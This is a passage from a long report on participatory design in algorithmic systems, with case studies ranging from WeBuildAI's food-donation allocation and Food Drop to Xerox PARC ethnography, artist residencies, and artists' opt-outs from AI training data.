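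Two of the union's organisers said FairFare helped them argue for transparency and decide what the bill should say. Their account is plausible, since they had their first report in October 2023, before the 2024 session. But they were speaking to researchers they hoped to keep working with, one of whom was a part-time organiser for the union. Calacci and colleagues say they can't trace any wording in the law to their data, and that extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80 percent, were often more persuasive than averages. The union also had an extra year to prepare, which might have been enough without the tool.

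### Consultation before a rule changes

British drivers and Colorado's organisers had to document pricing rules that were already in use. The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives an earlier role by requiring platforms to consult them on substantial changes, and replacing a fixed commission with dynamic pricing would almost certainly count as one. Governments can also consult drivers about the law itself, as Taiwan did over Uber.

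In EU law, consultation means an exchange of views, so a platform must discuss its plan with workers' representatives but can still go ahead over their objections. The directive gives the representatives some technical help by requiring a platform with more than 250 workers in a country to pay reasonable costs for their expert. Colorado's organisers had no such help with the bill that failed in 2023, but researchers who had won a grant provided it that summer. An expert could ask for a forecast of waiting times as well as pay per trip, and Uber's records suggest that British drivers lost most through waiting.

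The right to consultation excludes self-employed drivers and does not apply in Britain. Most EU countries missed the deadline for putting it into national law, and until they do, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. If countries adopt the rules at different times, researchers can compare changes in pay and waiting where consultation has begun with changes where it has not. This would be better evidence of whether consultation caused the changes than a before-and-after comparison in one country.

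## Case reports: participatory design projects

In participatory design, people who will use a system or be affected by it take part in decisions about it. The practice began largely with projects by trade unions, which were negotiating over workplace software about fifty years before Uber changed how it pays its British drivers. Researchers have since applied its methods to newspaper layout, food donations and gig work, often without a union's involvement.

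### What unions did in Scandinavia

In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist, to find out what computers would do to its members' jobs. Nygaard's team first planned to write reports for the union, but soon switched to helping local branches study the systems in their own factories and decide what to demand from management. These efforts led to written agreements with employers. A national agreement in 1975 gave workers a right to early information about new computer systems and let them choose a representative to deal with the subject.

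DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, worked in a similar way with local unions at four workplaces, including a newspaper and a locomotive repair shop. The unions could oppose a system or bargain over its use, but they had little influence over what vendors designed. UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1985, therefore tried to design an alternative. Graphic workers and researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked out what page-layout software should do, partly by acting out the work at mock workstations made of plywood and paper. At the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet, a supplier tested a system that drew on their ideas, but the system did not succeed commercially.

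The use of mock-ups outlasted the product. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American makers of office technology took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve their products and save time and money. The people who helped with those designs did not have to benefit from them. The Scandinavian unions had wanted a stronger position in negotiations, which is harder to copy than a workshop technique. For couriers who want a say over the weight *w*, the 1975 agreement is probably a better model than the mock-ups, because a company can ignore what it hears in a workshop.

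### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, asks designers to consider human values throughout a project. It has three parts. In the conceptual part, designers list who will use the system, who else it will affect, and which values are at stake. In the empirical part, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn how those people understand the values and trade them off. In the technical part, they examine how particular features help or hinder the values. Designers go back and forth between the parts as they learn more.

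On a delivery app, the conceptual part might add pedestrians to the list, since couriers in a hurry ride on pavements. Interviews could then show that couriers speed up mostly when the app displays a countdown, and a technical study could compare versions of the app with and without one.

The designers still make the decisions. One version of the method, for the bots that help edit Wikipedia, starts with what stakeholders think and ends with testing the result on them. But Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) point out in *WeBuildAI* that between these steps, designers interpret people's opinions and choose the trade-offs. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, however well the designers do it.

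The method does have one advantage over a committee made up of whoever turns up. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) credit it with drawing attention to indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system without using it. A careful designer can consider the couriers a cap would shut out, even though none of them is present to object.

### Who took part in WeBuildAI

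WeBuildAI tried to remove the designers' interpretation from the process. Lee and colleagues built it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A dispatcher chose the recipient for each donation, and a volunteer drove it there. On a busy day, dispatchers each had to place more than 100 donations, and they tended to pick recipients they remembered from recent days. A fifth of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

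The nonprofit wanted software that would reduce this workload and distribute the food more fairly, but it was unsure how to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas can end up with less.

Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. Everyone except the employees had answered an email from the nonprofit. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who completed a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers paid them $10 an hour.

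Nobody took part as a client of the pantries and shelters. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The lack of contact details was a real obstacle, but not knowing how the food is delivered is a weak reason for leaving clients out. They know things that matter to the decision, such as whether they can reach a pantry without a car, and they depend on the outcome more than anyone else. A pantry director may know them well but also has an interest in keeping the pantry stocked. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version.

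### From paired choices to a model of each person

The researchers picked eight factors that stakeholders had mentioned often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the type of food, the size of the recipient organisation, the time since it last received a donation, the number of donations it had received in three months, and the levels of poverty, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might hint at clients' race, gender or age.

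Each participant then chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. From these answers, software estimated how much weight the person gave each factor:

score = weight 1 × factor 1 + weight 2 × factor 2 + …

Suppose one volunteer's weights are −1 for travel time and 2 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A pantry with a short drive (0.25) and little poverty (0.2) scores −0.25 + 0.4 = 0.15. A pantry with a longer drive (0.5) and more poverty (0.6) scores −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.70.

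The model treats each judgment as the score plus a random error that follows a bell curve, so the volunteer may not always choose the second pantry. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that the volunteer will choose it about 65 percent of the time. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted choices fit the real ones as closely as possible.

In another session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. They later answered 50 new questions, which the researchers used to test both the handwritten rules and the learned models. Participants then saw how the two models worked and picked the one that represented them better. For the 14 people with full results, the learned models predicted 83 percent of the new answers on average, and the handwritten rules 78 percent. Of the 15 people who chose between the two, ten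 picked the learned model.

Participants could express different priorities depending on how the researchers asked. One employee wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more importance to travel time. She kept the model learned from her comparisons, although she found her own rule more idealistic. A man from a recipient organisation chose his own rule, which matched 76 percent of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90 percent, because he thought policy should start from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

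He chose the less accurate model, but it makes sense to let people overrule a model that copies their choices, because it also copies choices they would reject on reflection. The two sessions also raise a design problem that more data would not solve. The employee's ideals and her working habits are both hers, and a platform that asked couriers only one kind of question would learn about only one of them.

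As with San Francisco's school rankings, the form of the questions limited what people could ask for. WeBuildAI let participants weigh eight factors, through paired choices or handwritten rules, but they could not, for example, request a refrigerated van to reach distant pantries.

### How the models voted

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count adds up the points. Participants had first to decide how many votes each group should have. All but one of those asked thought it should depend on a group's role, and their proposals averaged out as follows:

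| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue employees | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donor organisations | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

An employee's model therefore counted for about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. Thirteen of the 15 people who proposed weights gave employees the most, reasoning that they ran the service and knew it best. Almost everyone, including the donors themselves, gave the least weight to donors, or tied them for last. Donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Although most of the group were outsiders, they gave nearly half of the voting power to employees. They seem to have cared more about who understood the service than about who depended on it, and clients might have divided the votes differently.

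The employees also kept the final decision. The software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher picks one. Nearly all the participants wanted a person to make this choice, because dispatchers have information the software lacks, such as which shelter makes peach pies.

Lee and colleagues think participants could hardly gain by giving false answers, because one model affects many unpredictable decisions. This seems too confident for recipient organisations. A pantry's size and location rarely change, so its representative could help it by always favouring similar organisations. But a pantry with 3 votes in 100 would not gain much.

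### What the votes would have changed

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 real donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

| Measure | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in clients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in clients' area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
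| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, from 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |

In the simulation, food went to somewhat poorer areas and a much wider range of organisations. Volunteers also drove slightly less, although the nonprofit had feared that fairness would mean longer trips. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or didn't handle the type of food, but it couldn't show whether volunteers would sign up for the new trips.

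The comparison shows little about what participation contributed. The dispatchers did not choose especially close recipients or spread their choices especially fairly, so almost any systematic rule could have done better. Choosing recipients at random gave an inequality index of 32, which was lower than the index for the participants' model. An engineer's rule that weighted the eight factors equally might also have improved on the dispatchers' choices, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one. Their baseline was the nonprofit's existing practice, which is reasonable for a manager deciding whether to adopt the software. Someone deciding whether to spend a year consulting people would also need a comparison with an expert's rule.

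The interviews are better evidence of what participation did. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about driving time, and learned from their models that many didn't. Employees also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. All the participants said the process made the algorithm and the nonprofit seem fairer, and eight came to sympathise more with the nonprofit. But one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Her reaction may have been justified, and an organisation that only wants goodwill might prefer not to show people this information.

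Researchers have kept using the participants' answers in new studies. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used models of 18 participants to test a method for working out how a decision-maker balances different people's interests. In August 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* used 45 answers from each of 19 participants, with the original researchers' permission. This is a good use of scarce data, though the participants may not know how their answers about a food pantry in Pittsburgh are now being used.

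### A rule that researchers chose

Alexandros Psomas, who co-wrote WeBuildAI, later worked on a similar problem without asking stakeholders to build the rule. Food Drop, a programme of the Indy Hunger Network in Indiana, finds food banks for truckloads of food that a shop or warehouse has refused. An employee used to arrange each match by hand, and a small share of food banks got most of the food. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the algorithm behind the system that replaced manual matching in April 2024.

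The rule compares two food banks, the one nearest the driver and the one nearest the driver's destination, and sends the load to whichever has received less food per food-insecure person it serves. Suppose the first has received 10,000 pounds for 20,000 people, or 0.5 pounds each, and the second has received 20,000 pounds for 50,000 people, or 0.4 pounds each. The load goes to the second, although it has received twice as much food in total.

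Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that the rule never sends a driver more than three times as far as the shortest route that passes through any food bank. In the worst case, a driver's destination is 10 miles east and has a food bank, but another food bank just under 10 miles west has had less food. The rule sends the driver west and then back past the starting point, a trip of almost 30 miles instead of 10. They also prove that any rule with a limit below three can't guarantee a meaningful degree of fairness. In simulations of Indiana, drivers went only 12 percent further than the shortest route on average, and the amount of food per person soon became almost equal across food banks.

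These results don't establish whether Food Drop or WeBuildAI has the better rule, because Food Drop moves truckloads across a state, WeBuildAI moves carloads around a city, and they measure fairness differently. But Food Drop shows, at least in simulation, that researchers can make a skewed allocation less skewed without a participatory process. Its rule is also simpler than WeBuildAI's, which combines the votes of 23 models, so a food bank can easily check a match it disagrees with.

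The researchers had to make a value choice to get that simplicity. Their measure treats all food-insecure people alike, however far they live from a supermarket. Some WeBuildAI participants would have objected, since they gave extra weight to areas with poor access to fresh food. Food banks can refuse a load, and after five refusals the system hands the match to a person, but refusing food is a poor way to dispute the definition of fairness. Asking food banks and their clients to choose between a few measures would have taken far less than a year and still left experts to design the algorithm.

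### Tools that workers use without permission

412 Food Rescue invited people to change its rules, but commercial platforms usually don't invite their workers to do so. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, clients could reject finished work and keep the payment, while workers had no official way to warn one another. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, which lets workers review clients and see others' reviews while they browse for tasks. Birhane and colleagues cite it as a tool that workers use to assess their employers and support each other.

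Turkopticon gave workers reviews of clients without needing a vote, a committee or Amazon's consent, which makes it quicker to set up than a negotiated agreement. But a review can't recover an unpaid fee or change the rule that allowed the client to withhold it. Knowing which clients are bad is also less useful to workers who can't afford to turn down tasks.

Birhane and colleagues contrast projects like this with participation that amounts to labour. More than 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries checked the images in ImageNet, which researchers use to train and test image recognition. Their judgments shaped the data, but they had no say over what it was for.

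Min Kyung Lee, who led WeBuildAI, and others have also proposed using participatory design to build management software meant to promote workers' well-being. Gig workers can bring useful knowledge to such projects. Drivers, for example, warned the FairFare team that they could lose their accounts over passengers' complaints. A research team can design a dispatch rule with couriers, but only the operator can put it into the app, and the operator may lose money by doing so. Unless a law, a union or competition for couriers gives the operator a reason to adopt the design, it may remain a prototype.

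### How much power participants usually have

Two reviews suggest that participants in academic AI projects seldom have much power. One, by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, covered 80 research articles. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports that in most of them, stakeholders could not influence the system's core objectives. The other review, by Eric Corbett and colleagues, placed projects on Arnstein's ladder. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that both reviews found projects tended to inform or consult people rather than share decisions with them.

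Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of participation-washing, in which an organisation presents a process as participatory when the participants can change little. They want researchers to examine every way people contribute to AI, including when their data is used for training and they get little in return. This broad view is useful because it shows that the same person can be a data source, a paid labeller and a workshop guest without helping to choose a goal. Consultation can still provide useful information even when participants don't choose the goals. For example, WeBuildAI's employees could have learned from a survey that volunteers didn't mind driving.

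Kallina and colleagues looked for the same gap in industry. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems, and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power. Only 11 percent of the developers said they involved stakeholders to give affected people agency, while 58 percent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 percent wanted to make the product easier to use.

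| Group | Developers who said their system affects it | Developers who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Most outside involvement came late, when people tested a prototype or its screens. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's objective together with users or affected people, and nearly all said that management had set it. Eight said that their company's commercial interests can conflict with what stakeholders want.

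Most of the survey's participants came from a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and each described a single system, so the exact percentages may not hold for the industry. But the pattern fits companies' incentives. A delivery company has an obvious reason to ask customers whether its buttons are clear and much less reason to ask couriers whether speed should be the goal. Guidance that only recommends participation is unlikely to change those incentives, which is an argument for legally requiring companies to consult.

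### Owning the data, or only helping to make it

Birhane and colleagues examine three projects that differ mainly in who controlled the result. In the first, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages. They moved freely between roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced benchmarks for translation from English into 39 languages. But because they shared their work openly, companies could use it in commercial products without supporting the people who made it.

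In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies and set conditions for any use, including direct benefit to Māori. Drivers who pool their trip records face a similar choice about sharing them, since open data would help researchers but could also help the platform or its competitors.

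The third project, the Data Cards Playbook, gives teams templates and exercises for documenting datasets. Participants have fixed tasks. They can improve the documentation but have little room to question what the data is for, so a well-documented dataset can still go into a system that harms them.

Birhane and colleagues accept participation as a method but deny that it can replace democratic government. They point out that British colonial rulers in Africa governed through local chiefs and used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. A platform could likewise claim legitimacy by citing a couriers' panel when a city proposes a pay floor. The panel may be sincere and useful, but voters can't remove its members or the company that appointed them.

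### Why the published record looks better than it should

Failed projects are less likely to become research papers. A team that loses its participants halfway has little to report, and a company has no reason to publicise a consultation it ignored. Even a critical study can end up with a sample skewed in this way. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for participatory AI projects with a good reputation, using papers from a research workshop and recommendations. They contacted 34 people and interviewed 18 who run such projects. Many of the people they contacted in industry and government declined because of workload or worries about anonymity, which left two interviewees from industry and one from government.

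Even in these projects, the interviewees found it much harder to involve people whom a system affects indirectly than to involve its users. One said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing the algorithms that help diagnose them. Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge that a project's reputation doesn't guarantee its participants benefited, and they didn't interview the participants.

Selection can also happen within a project. Eight of WeBuildAI's 23 participants stopped after the early sessions because their schedules or jobs changed. The 15 who stayed gave the later interviews about trust and fairness, and they may have liked the process more than those who left. The interviewers had also designed the system. One participant said he considered the system fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That relationship would be hard to repeat in a city with thousands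 of couriers.

Supporters of participation may choose expert-led projects that failed as their examples. Lee and colleagues cite software that Boston commissioned to set fairer school start times and abandoned after protests. Participation looks essential if WeBuildAI is compared with that failure, but the case for it looks weaker if the comparison is with Food Drop. A fairer comparison would require listing projects when they start and later reporting whether the participants stayed, what they changed and whether anyone used the result.

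Birhane and colleagues argue that some benefits of participation, such as confidence, new skills and social ties, appear slowly and don't fit a cost-benefit analysis. They are probably right, and the WeBuildAI interviews revealed several effects that the project's maps and distances would not have shown. But the argument also makes it easy to defend any project that shows no results. Organisers who promise influence can at least report which decisions changed because of what participants said.

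### Whether participation can grow

WeBuildAI held four or five sessions with most of its 23 participants, while a large platform has customers and workers in hundreds of cities. In *Participation versus scale*, Meg Young and colleagues describe the tension between participatory methods, which depend on local relationships, and commercial AI systems, which one company develops centrally for use everywhere. They don't think the tension is permanent. Companies spent heavily to make their systems work across many places, and participation would also need investment, in lasting organisations and staff rather than one-off workshops. The Norwegian unions already had such organisations, which helps explain why their agreements outlasted the research project.

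Projects can reach more people by working with groups that already represent them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines software that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The city describes the software in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people from the city government, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices mapped how the whole system worked. Their knowledge helped the researchers identify dangers that the register did not reveal, including wrongful denials of benefits and people's inability to contest them.

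The researchers didn't compare the group's map with one by safety experts working alone, so part of the gain may have come from careful analysis rather than participation. They also didn't include people who had applied for benefits. Still, an ombudsman hears from many claimants and has the time and standing to question officials, so eight well-chosen intermediaries may notice more than eight random residents. The finding also suggests that the public register campaigners want from delivery companies would be a useful start but wouldn't show couriers everything that can go wrong.

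*Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a proposal for AI in journalism, replaces Arnstein's ladder with a board that shows both how deeply people take part and how much of the system their participation covers. People can have different positions on the board for different matters and don't have to climb towards full control. Couriers, for example, could share decisions about pay but only receive reports about fraud checks. An operator might let people participate deeply only where little is at stake, so someone outside the company should be able to see the whole board.

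A more technical proposal would let people contribute parts of the AI system itself. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 236 researchers for language models they had trained for their own purposes, and received 61. They combined up to 32 of these, using methods that included sending each question to the most suitable model, having the models respond to one another's answers, and merging the models' internal settings. Across 15 tasks, the best combinations did up to 15 percent better than the strongest comparison model. The comparison models included both single-developer and jointly built ones, mostly from around 2024.

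Like WeBuildAI, the design gives each contributor a model that acts for them. In principle, couriers, restaurants and customers could each supply one to a delivery platform. Feng and colleagues say that contributors could also withdraw their models, which would give couriers leverage that a survey does not.

So far the contributors are academics who can train a language model, and the paper presents the work as a prototype. The organisers also kept control of the most important choice, which was which models to use. They ranked all 61 on a set of tests and used the best 32 for their main results. If a delivery platform chose models by how well they predicted fast deliveries, it might never include one built to protect couriers' waiting time.

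Withdrawing a contribution may also be harder than it sounds. Simple routing, which keeps each contribution separate, often performed worse as the number of models grew. The three most successful methods all retrained or adjusted the contributed models. Removing one contributor's influence from a system built that way would probably mean repeating much of that work, and the contributor would have to trust the operator to do it. The Māori speakers kept their recordings, so they didn't have to rely on anyone else to delete them.

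## Case reports: social scientists and artists in technical projects

Unlike the pantry directors and drivers in participatory projects, social scientists and artists usually have no stake in the result and join a technical team because somebody thinks their skills will help. They may change a specification, criticise the technology in public, or make a product more attractive. One person can do all three, but only changing the specification directly alters what a system does.

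### Suchman at Xerox PARC

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC) as an intern in 1979, according to Szymanski and Whalen's *Making Work Visible*. She had planned to study everyday life in a large company. But the computer scientists she met were modelling office procedures so that software could carry them out, and she doubted that office work was anything like a program. To find out, she sat with the accounting staff while they processed expense reports and bills.

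Suchman (2000) explains in *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability* that the procedures were closer to a description of what a finished file should look like to an auditor than to step-by-step instructions. The staff had to work out how to get there in each case, and their supervisor was good at finding a legitimate way to handle an unusual trip. Suchman concluded that software should automate the tedious parts and leave people room for judgment. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue had that kind of room because they kept the final choice among the twelve highest-ranked recipients.

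Xerox's office automation researchers liked part of this argument, because if clerical work required knowledge, that justified the knowledge-based systems they were moving towards. Suchman's wider point was less convenient, because acting on it would have meant reconsidering people's jobs and pay as well as their software. In a later study of a law firm, she compared a lawyer with a temporary worker who coded documents for large lawsuits. Both did tedious tasks and had to reason about the case, and she thought the temporary worker could probably have taken on more of the lawyer's work.

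The photocopiers in Suchman's video of struggling users already had a big green start button, according to an article from PARC in UX Magazine. The article corrects a popular story that engineers invented the button after watching the video. Her study found a deeper fault in the design, which assumed that the machine could infer users' goals from its sensors and a fixed model of their plans. In practice, users were trying to work out what the machine would do. The article also advertises PARC's research services, but the correction is credible because it removes the most marketable part of the story.

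Suchman started her own group at PARC in 1989. *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project*, by group members Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, describes how they took prototypes based on real cases to a workplace to connect designers with the people who would use the technology. The group disbanded in 2000, according to Suchman's *Work practice and technology* (2011). Three years later, Xerox began teaching its consultants the group's method of studying work, according to *Making work visible*.

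Who receives the findings matters as much as the method. Suchman pointed out that anthropologists had once served colonial administrators by explaining colonized people to them, and she worried that corporate anthropology could do the same for managers. An ethnographer studying a delivery app might learn how couriers avoid orders with long waits. The operator could respond by paying for waiting time or by preventing couriers from avoiding these orders.

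### Social scientists in laboratories

Suchman studied people who would use technology, whereas Erik Fisher's Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) programme placed social scientists and humanists in laboratories with the people making it. The visiting scholar regularly discusses with a researcher what prompted their current decisions, what they are considering, what the alternatives are, and what might follow.

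The programme's summary, *Sociotechnical Integration Research*, describes three stages. At first, social and ethical considerations affect technical choices without anyone noticing. Researchers then begin to notice these considerations, and finally take them into account deliberately. For example, an engineer might set the courier's waiting weight *w* to zero to get a prototype running. A visitor could ask who would wait longer as a result and what other values the engineer had considered. The engineer might still choose zero, since STIR leaves the decision with her.

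*Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) reports on the pilot. Fisher tried only to make people aware that they could alter their research decisions, not to alter any himself. One researcher changed several decisions as a result. Fisher and Mahajan found that the conversations added value to the research without hampering it, which answers the worry that a visitor would slow everyone down.

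The programme later reached more than twenty laboratories on three continents, according to CSPO, the research consortium at Arizona State University where Fisher works. A STIR annual report from CSPO says typical outcomes include changes in what researchers say and do, and treats these changes as signs that people have learned about their role in shaping technology.

A change in how people talk is weaker evidence than a change in a design, and the programme's own scholars documented both. The laboratories had also agreed to host a visitor, so their staff may have been unusually open to the questions. Researchers often revise their plans, so comparison with a similar laboratory that had no visitor would help to show how many of the changes would have happened anyway. Even a change that the visitor clearly caused may not be an improvement. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, write that new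 policies press laboratories to address the social side of their work in ways that could influence the science, "presumably for the better".

### Four programmes for artists

Two engineers and two artists founded Experiments in Art and Technology (E.A.T.) in New York in 1966. It matched artists, who chose the goal, with engineers who could help them build it. For the Pepsi pavilion at the 1970 world's fair in Osaka, Fujiko Nakaya wanted a cloud of fog that visitors could walk through, made of pure water instead of chemicals. The physicist Thomas Mee developed a system of fine nozzles to produce it, and his company went on to sell fog systems to industry. Nakaya had changed a technical specification, though not one that determines who gets paid. Most of the evidence for E.A.T.'s influence comes from cases like this one, told by participants and historians.

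In London the same year, Barbara Steveni and John Latham set up the Artist Placement Group with other artists. It asked companies and government departments to pay an artist under an "open brief", with no duty to make an artwork or solve a particular problem. In the mid-1970s the Scottish Office hosted Latham, who proposed treating the huge heaps of oil-shale waste in West Lothian as monuments instead of clearing them. Some of the heaps are now legally protected, but Latham's influence on that is uncertain because their industrial history alone would justify it. The Arts Council had already withdrawn the group's funding, complaining that it was more interested in social engineering than in art. That complaint was about what counts as art, so it is little evidence of whether the placements worked.

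PARC began its own artist-in-residence programme in 1993, under Rich Gold. It paired artists with researchers who used similar technology, and each side could pursue its own interests. The writer Judy Malloy and the researcher Cathy Marshall, for instance, turned memories they had exchanged by email into *Forward Anywhere*, a work of electronic fiction. The fullest account of the programme is *Art and Innovation* (1999), edited by Craig Harris and written largely by participants. It is a good source on what they enjoyed and learned, but readers can't tell from their testimony whether Xerox's products would have been different without them.

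The European Commission's much larger S+T+ARTS programme (science, technology and the arts) has supported hundreds of collaborations since 2016, according to S+T+ARTS Prize (2023). Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, describes one strand that organised, financed and supervised 45 residencies within technology projects. The artists therefore joined projects that already had a technical purpose. One residency led to Magic Lining, clothing with a vibrating lining that can change how wearers perceive their bodies.

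Another strand, S+T+ARTS in the City, had artists work on 11 regional problems over nine months. *S+T+ARTS in the City Residencies Impact Report* (Anglada, Alsina and colleagues, 2024) formally assesses the residencies using a set of performance indicators, but its stated objective is to demonstrate the "transformative potential" of such collaborations. Someone deciding whether to hire an artist would also want to know what the same teams could have done with the same money but no artist.

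### Whether residencies are mainly publicity

Sceptics object that a residency gives the host an attractive exhibition and a reputation for openness without changing the host's objectives. The language of S+T+ARTS partly supports this objection. The European Commission's *ICT ART CONNECT* (2015), an early study for the programme, praises artists' "critical but constructive approach" and their "close-to-market outputs". VERTIGO's *Final Public Report*, from the project that organised the residencies, describes the arts as a catalyst of technological innovation. An artist who decided that a product should not exist would be hard to fit into a programme described in these terms.

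A host's motives don't determine what the artist achieves. Pepsi wanted an attraction for a world's fair, and Nakaya's fog was one, but making it also required a new technique. Publicity can help a critic too, because an exhibition reaches people who would never see an internal memo. For example, a film of a courier waiting without pay would be awkward publicity for a delivery company.

A residency's contract is therefore a better guide to the artist's influence than the sponsor's motives are. An artist who can see the specification, propose changes to it and publish a refusal has some influence over the host. The Artist Placement Group's open brief protected artists from having to be useful, but it didn't oblige anyone to act on their findings. If a contract doesn't grant those rights, it is safest to assume that the residency will affect how a product looks more than whom it serves.

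### Asking AI developers to leave art out

The musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst have worked directly on the rules of the market for AI training data. Image and music generators learn from millions of existing works, which developers have often copied without asking. Herndon and Dryhurst helped found Spawning, a company whose website, Have I Been Trained?, lets artists search for their work in a large set of training images and ask developers to leave it out.

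Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed to honour the opt-out requests in a future version. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that about 40,000 requests came through the website and more than 79 million through agreements with platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reports that Stability AI removed the works from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. If so, the artists changed a specification for the models' training data, though the claim comes from Spawning, which runs the registry and counts Stability AI as a partner.

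Artists did not get a general right to refuse the use of their work in training. In a statement to the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) repeated its promise to let artists opt out but called training fair use, which does not require permission. It presented the opt-outs as a response to creators' strong feelings, and a company can withdraw such a concession. Artists have a stronger position in the European Union, where commercial developers may use copyrighted works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in an appropriate way.

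Critics think opting out puts the work on the wrong people. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* argues that developers are passing a cost of their business on to artists. Only about one request in 2,000 came through the website, and The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reports that the removed images made up about 3 percent of the training images. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* reports that when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10 percent did.

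Low figures like these are hard to interpret because some members may have wanted the deal, while others may not have read the email. The default probably made a difference here, since delivery customers tipped far less when apps moved the prompt to a later screen. The registry also depends on developers choosing to check it, and a catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, lists its public site as under maintenance.

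### A licence for fifteen choirs

Herndon and Dryhurst's next project used recordings of people who had agreed to take part. They wrote a songbook designed to produce good training data, and 15 British choirs recorded it for *The Call*, a 2024 exhibition at London's Serpentine gallery. Researchers at the French music institute IRCAM and engineers at Stability AI helped train the models. The artists told The Art Newspaper (2024) that they wanted to offer "a beautiful way to make AI" and a procedure that others could carry on.

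Serpentine's technology team set up a trusted data intermediary, an organisation that manages the recordings and negotiates with developers on the singers' behalf. Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, describe how it asked the singers what they wanted through online meetings, a survey and a vote on Polis, a discussion tool that groups people by how they vote.

Only 4 percent of the singers surveyed were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but more than 25 percent were uncomfortable with other people training one. A single yes-or-no question about AI training would have missed this difference. Ding and colleagues take it as a sign that openness about data reduces distrust. The singers may also have trusted the two artists more because they had met them and knew nothing about who else might train a model. More than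 92 percent wanted credit for their choir, while 34 percent wanted it for themselves.

On Polis, 37 people cast more than 700 votes and fell into three groups. Two groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. But 90 percent of voters agreed to share the recordings with people who followed the licence, and about 80 percent supported non-commercial use with credit if users released their own work on the same terms. The choirs had hundreds of singers, so the 37 voters were a small minority, and probably a keen one.

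The licence Serpentine (2025) published follows these answers fairly closely. It allows non-commercial artistic, educational, research and private uses, and requires users to credit the source and share any published model on similar terms. It forbids users to extract a soloist's voice. It also forbids them to pass on the recordings, which is stricter than the standard licence Ding and colleagues had suggested and closer to what the two cautious groups wanted.

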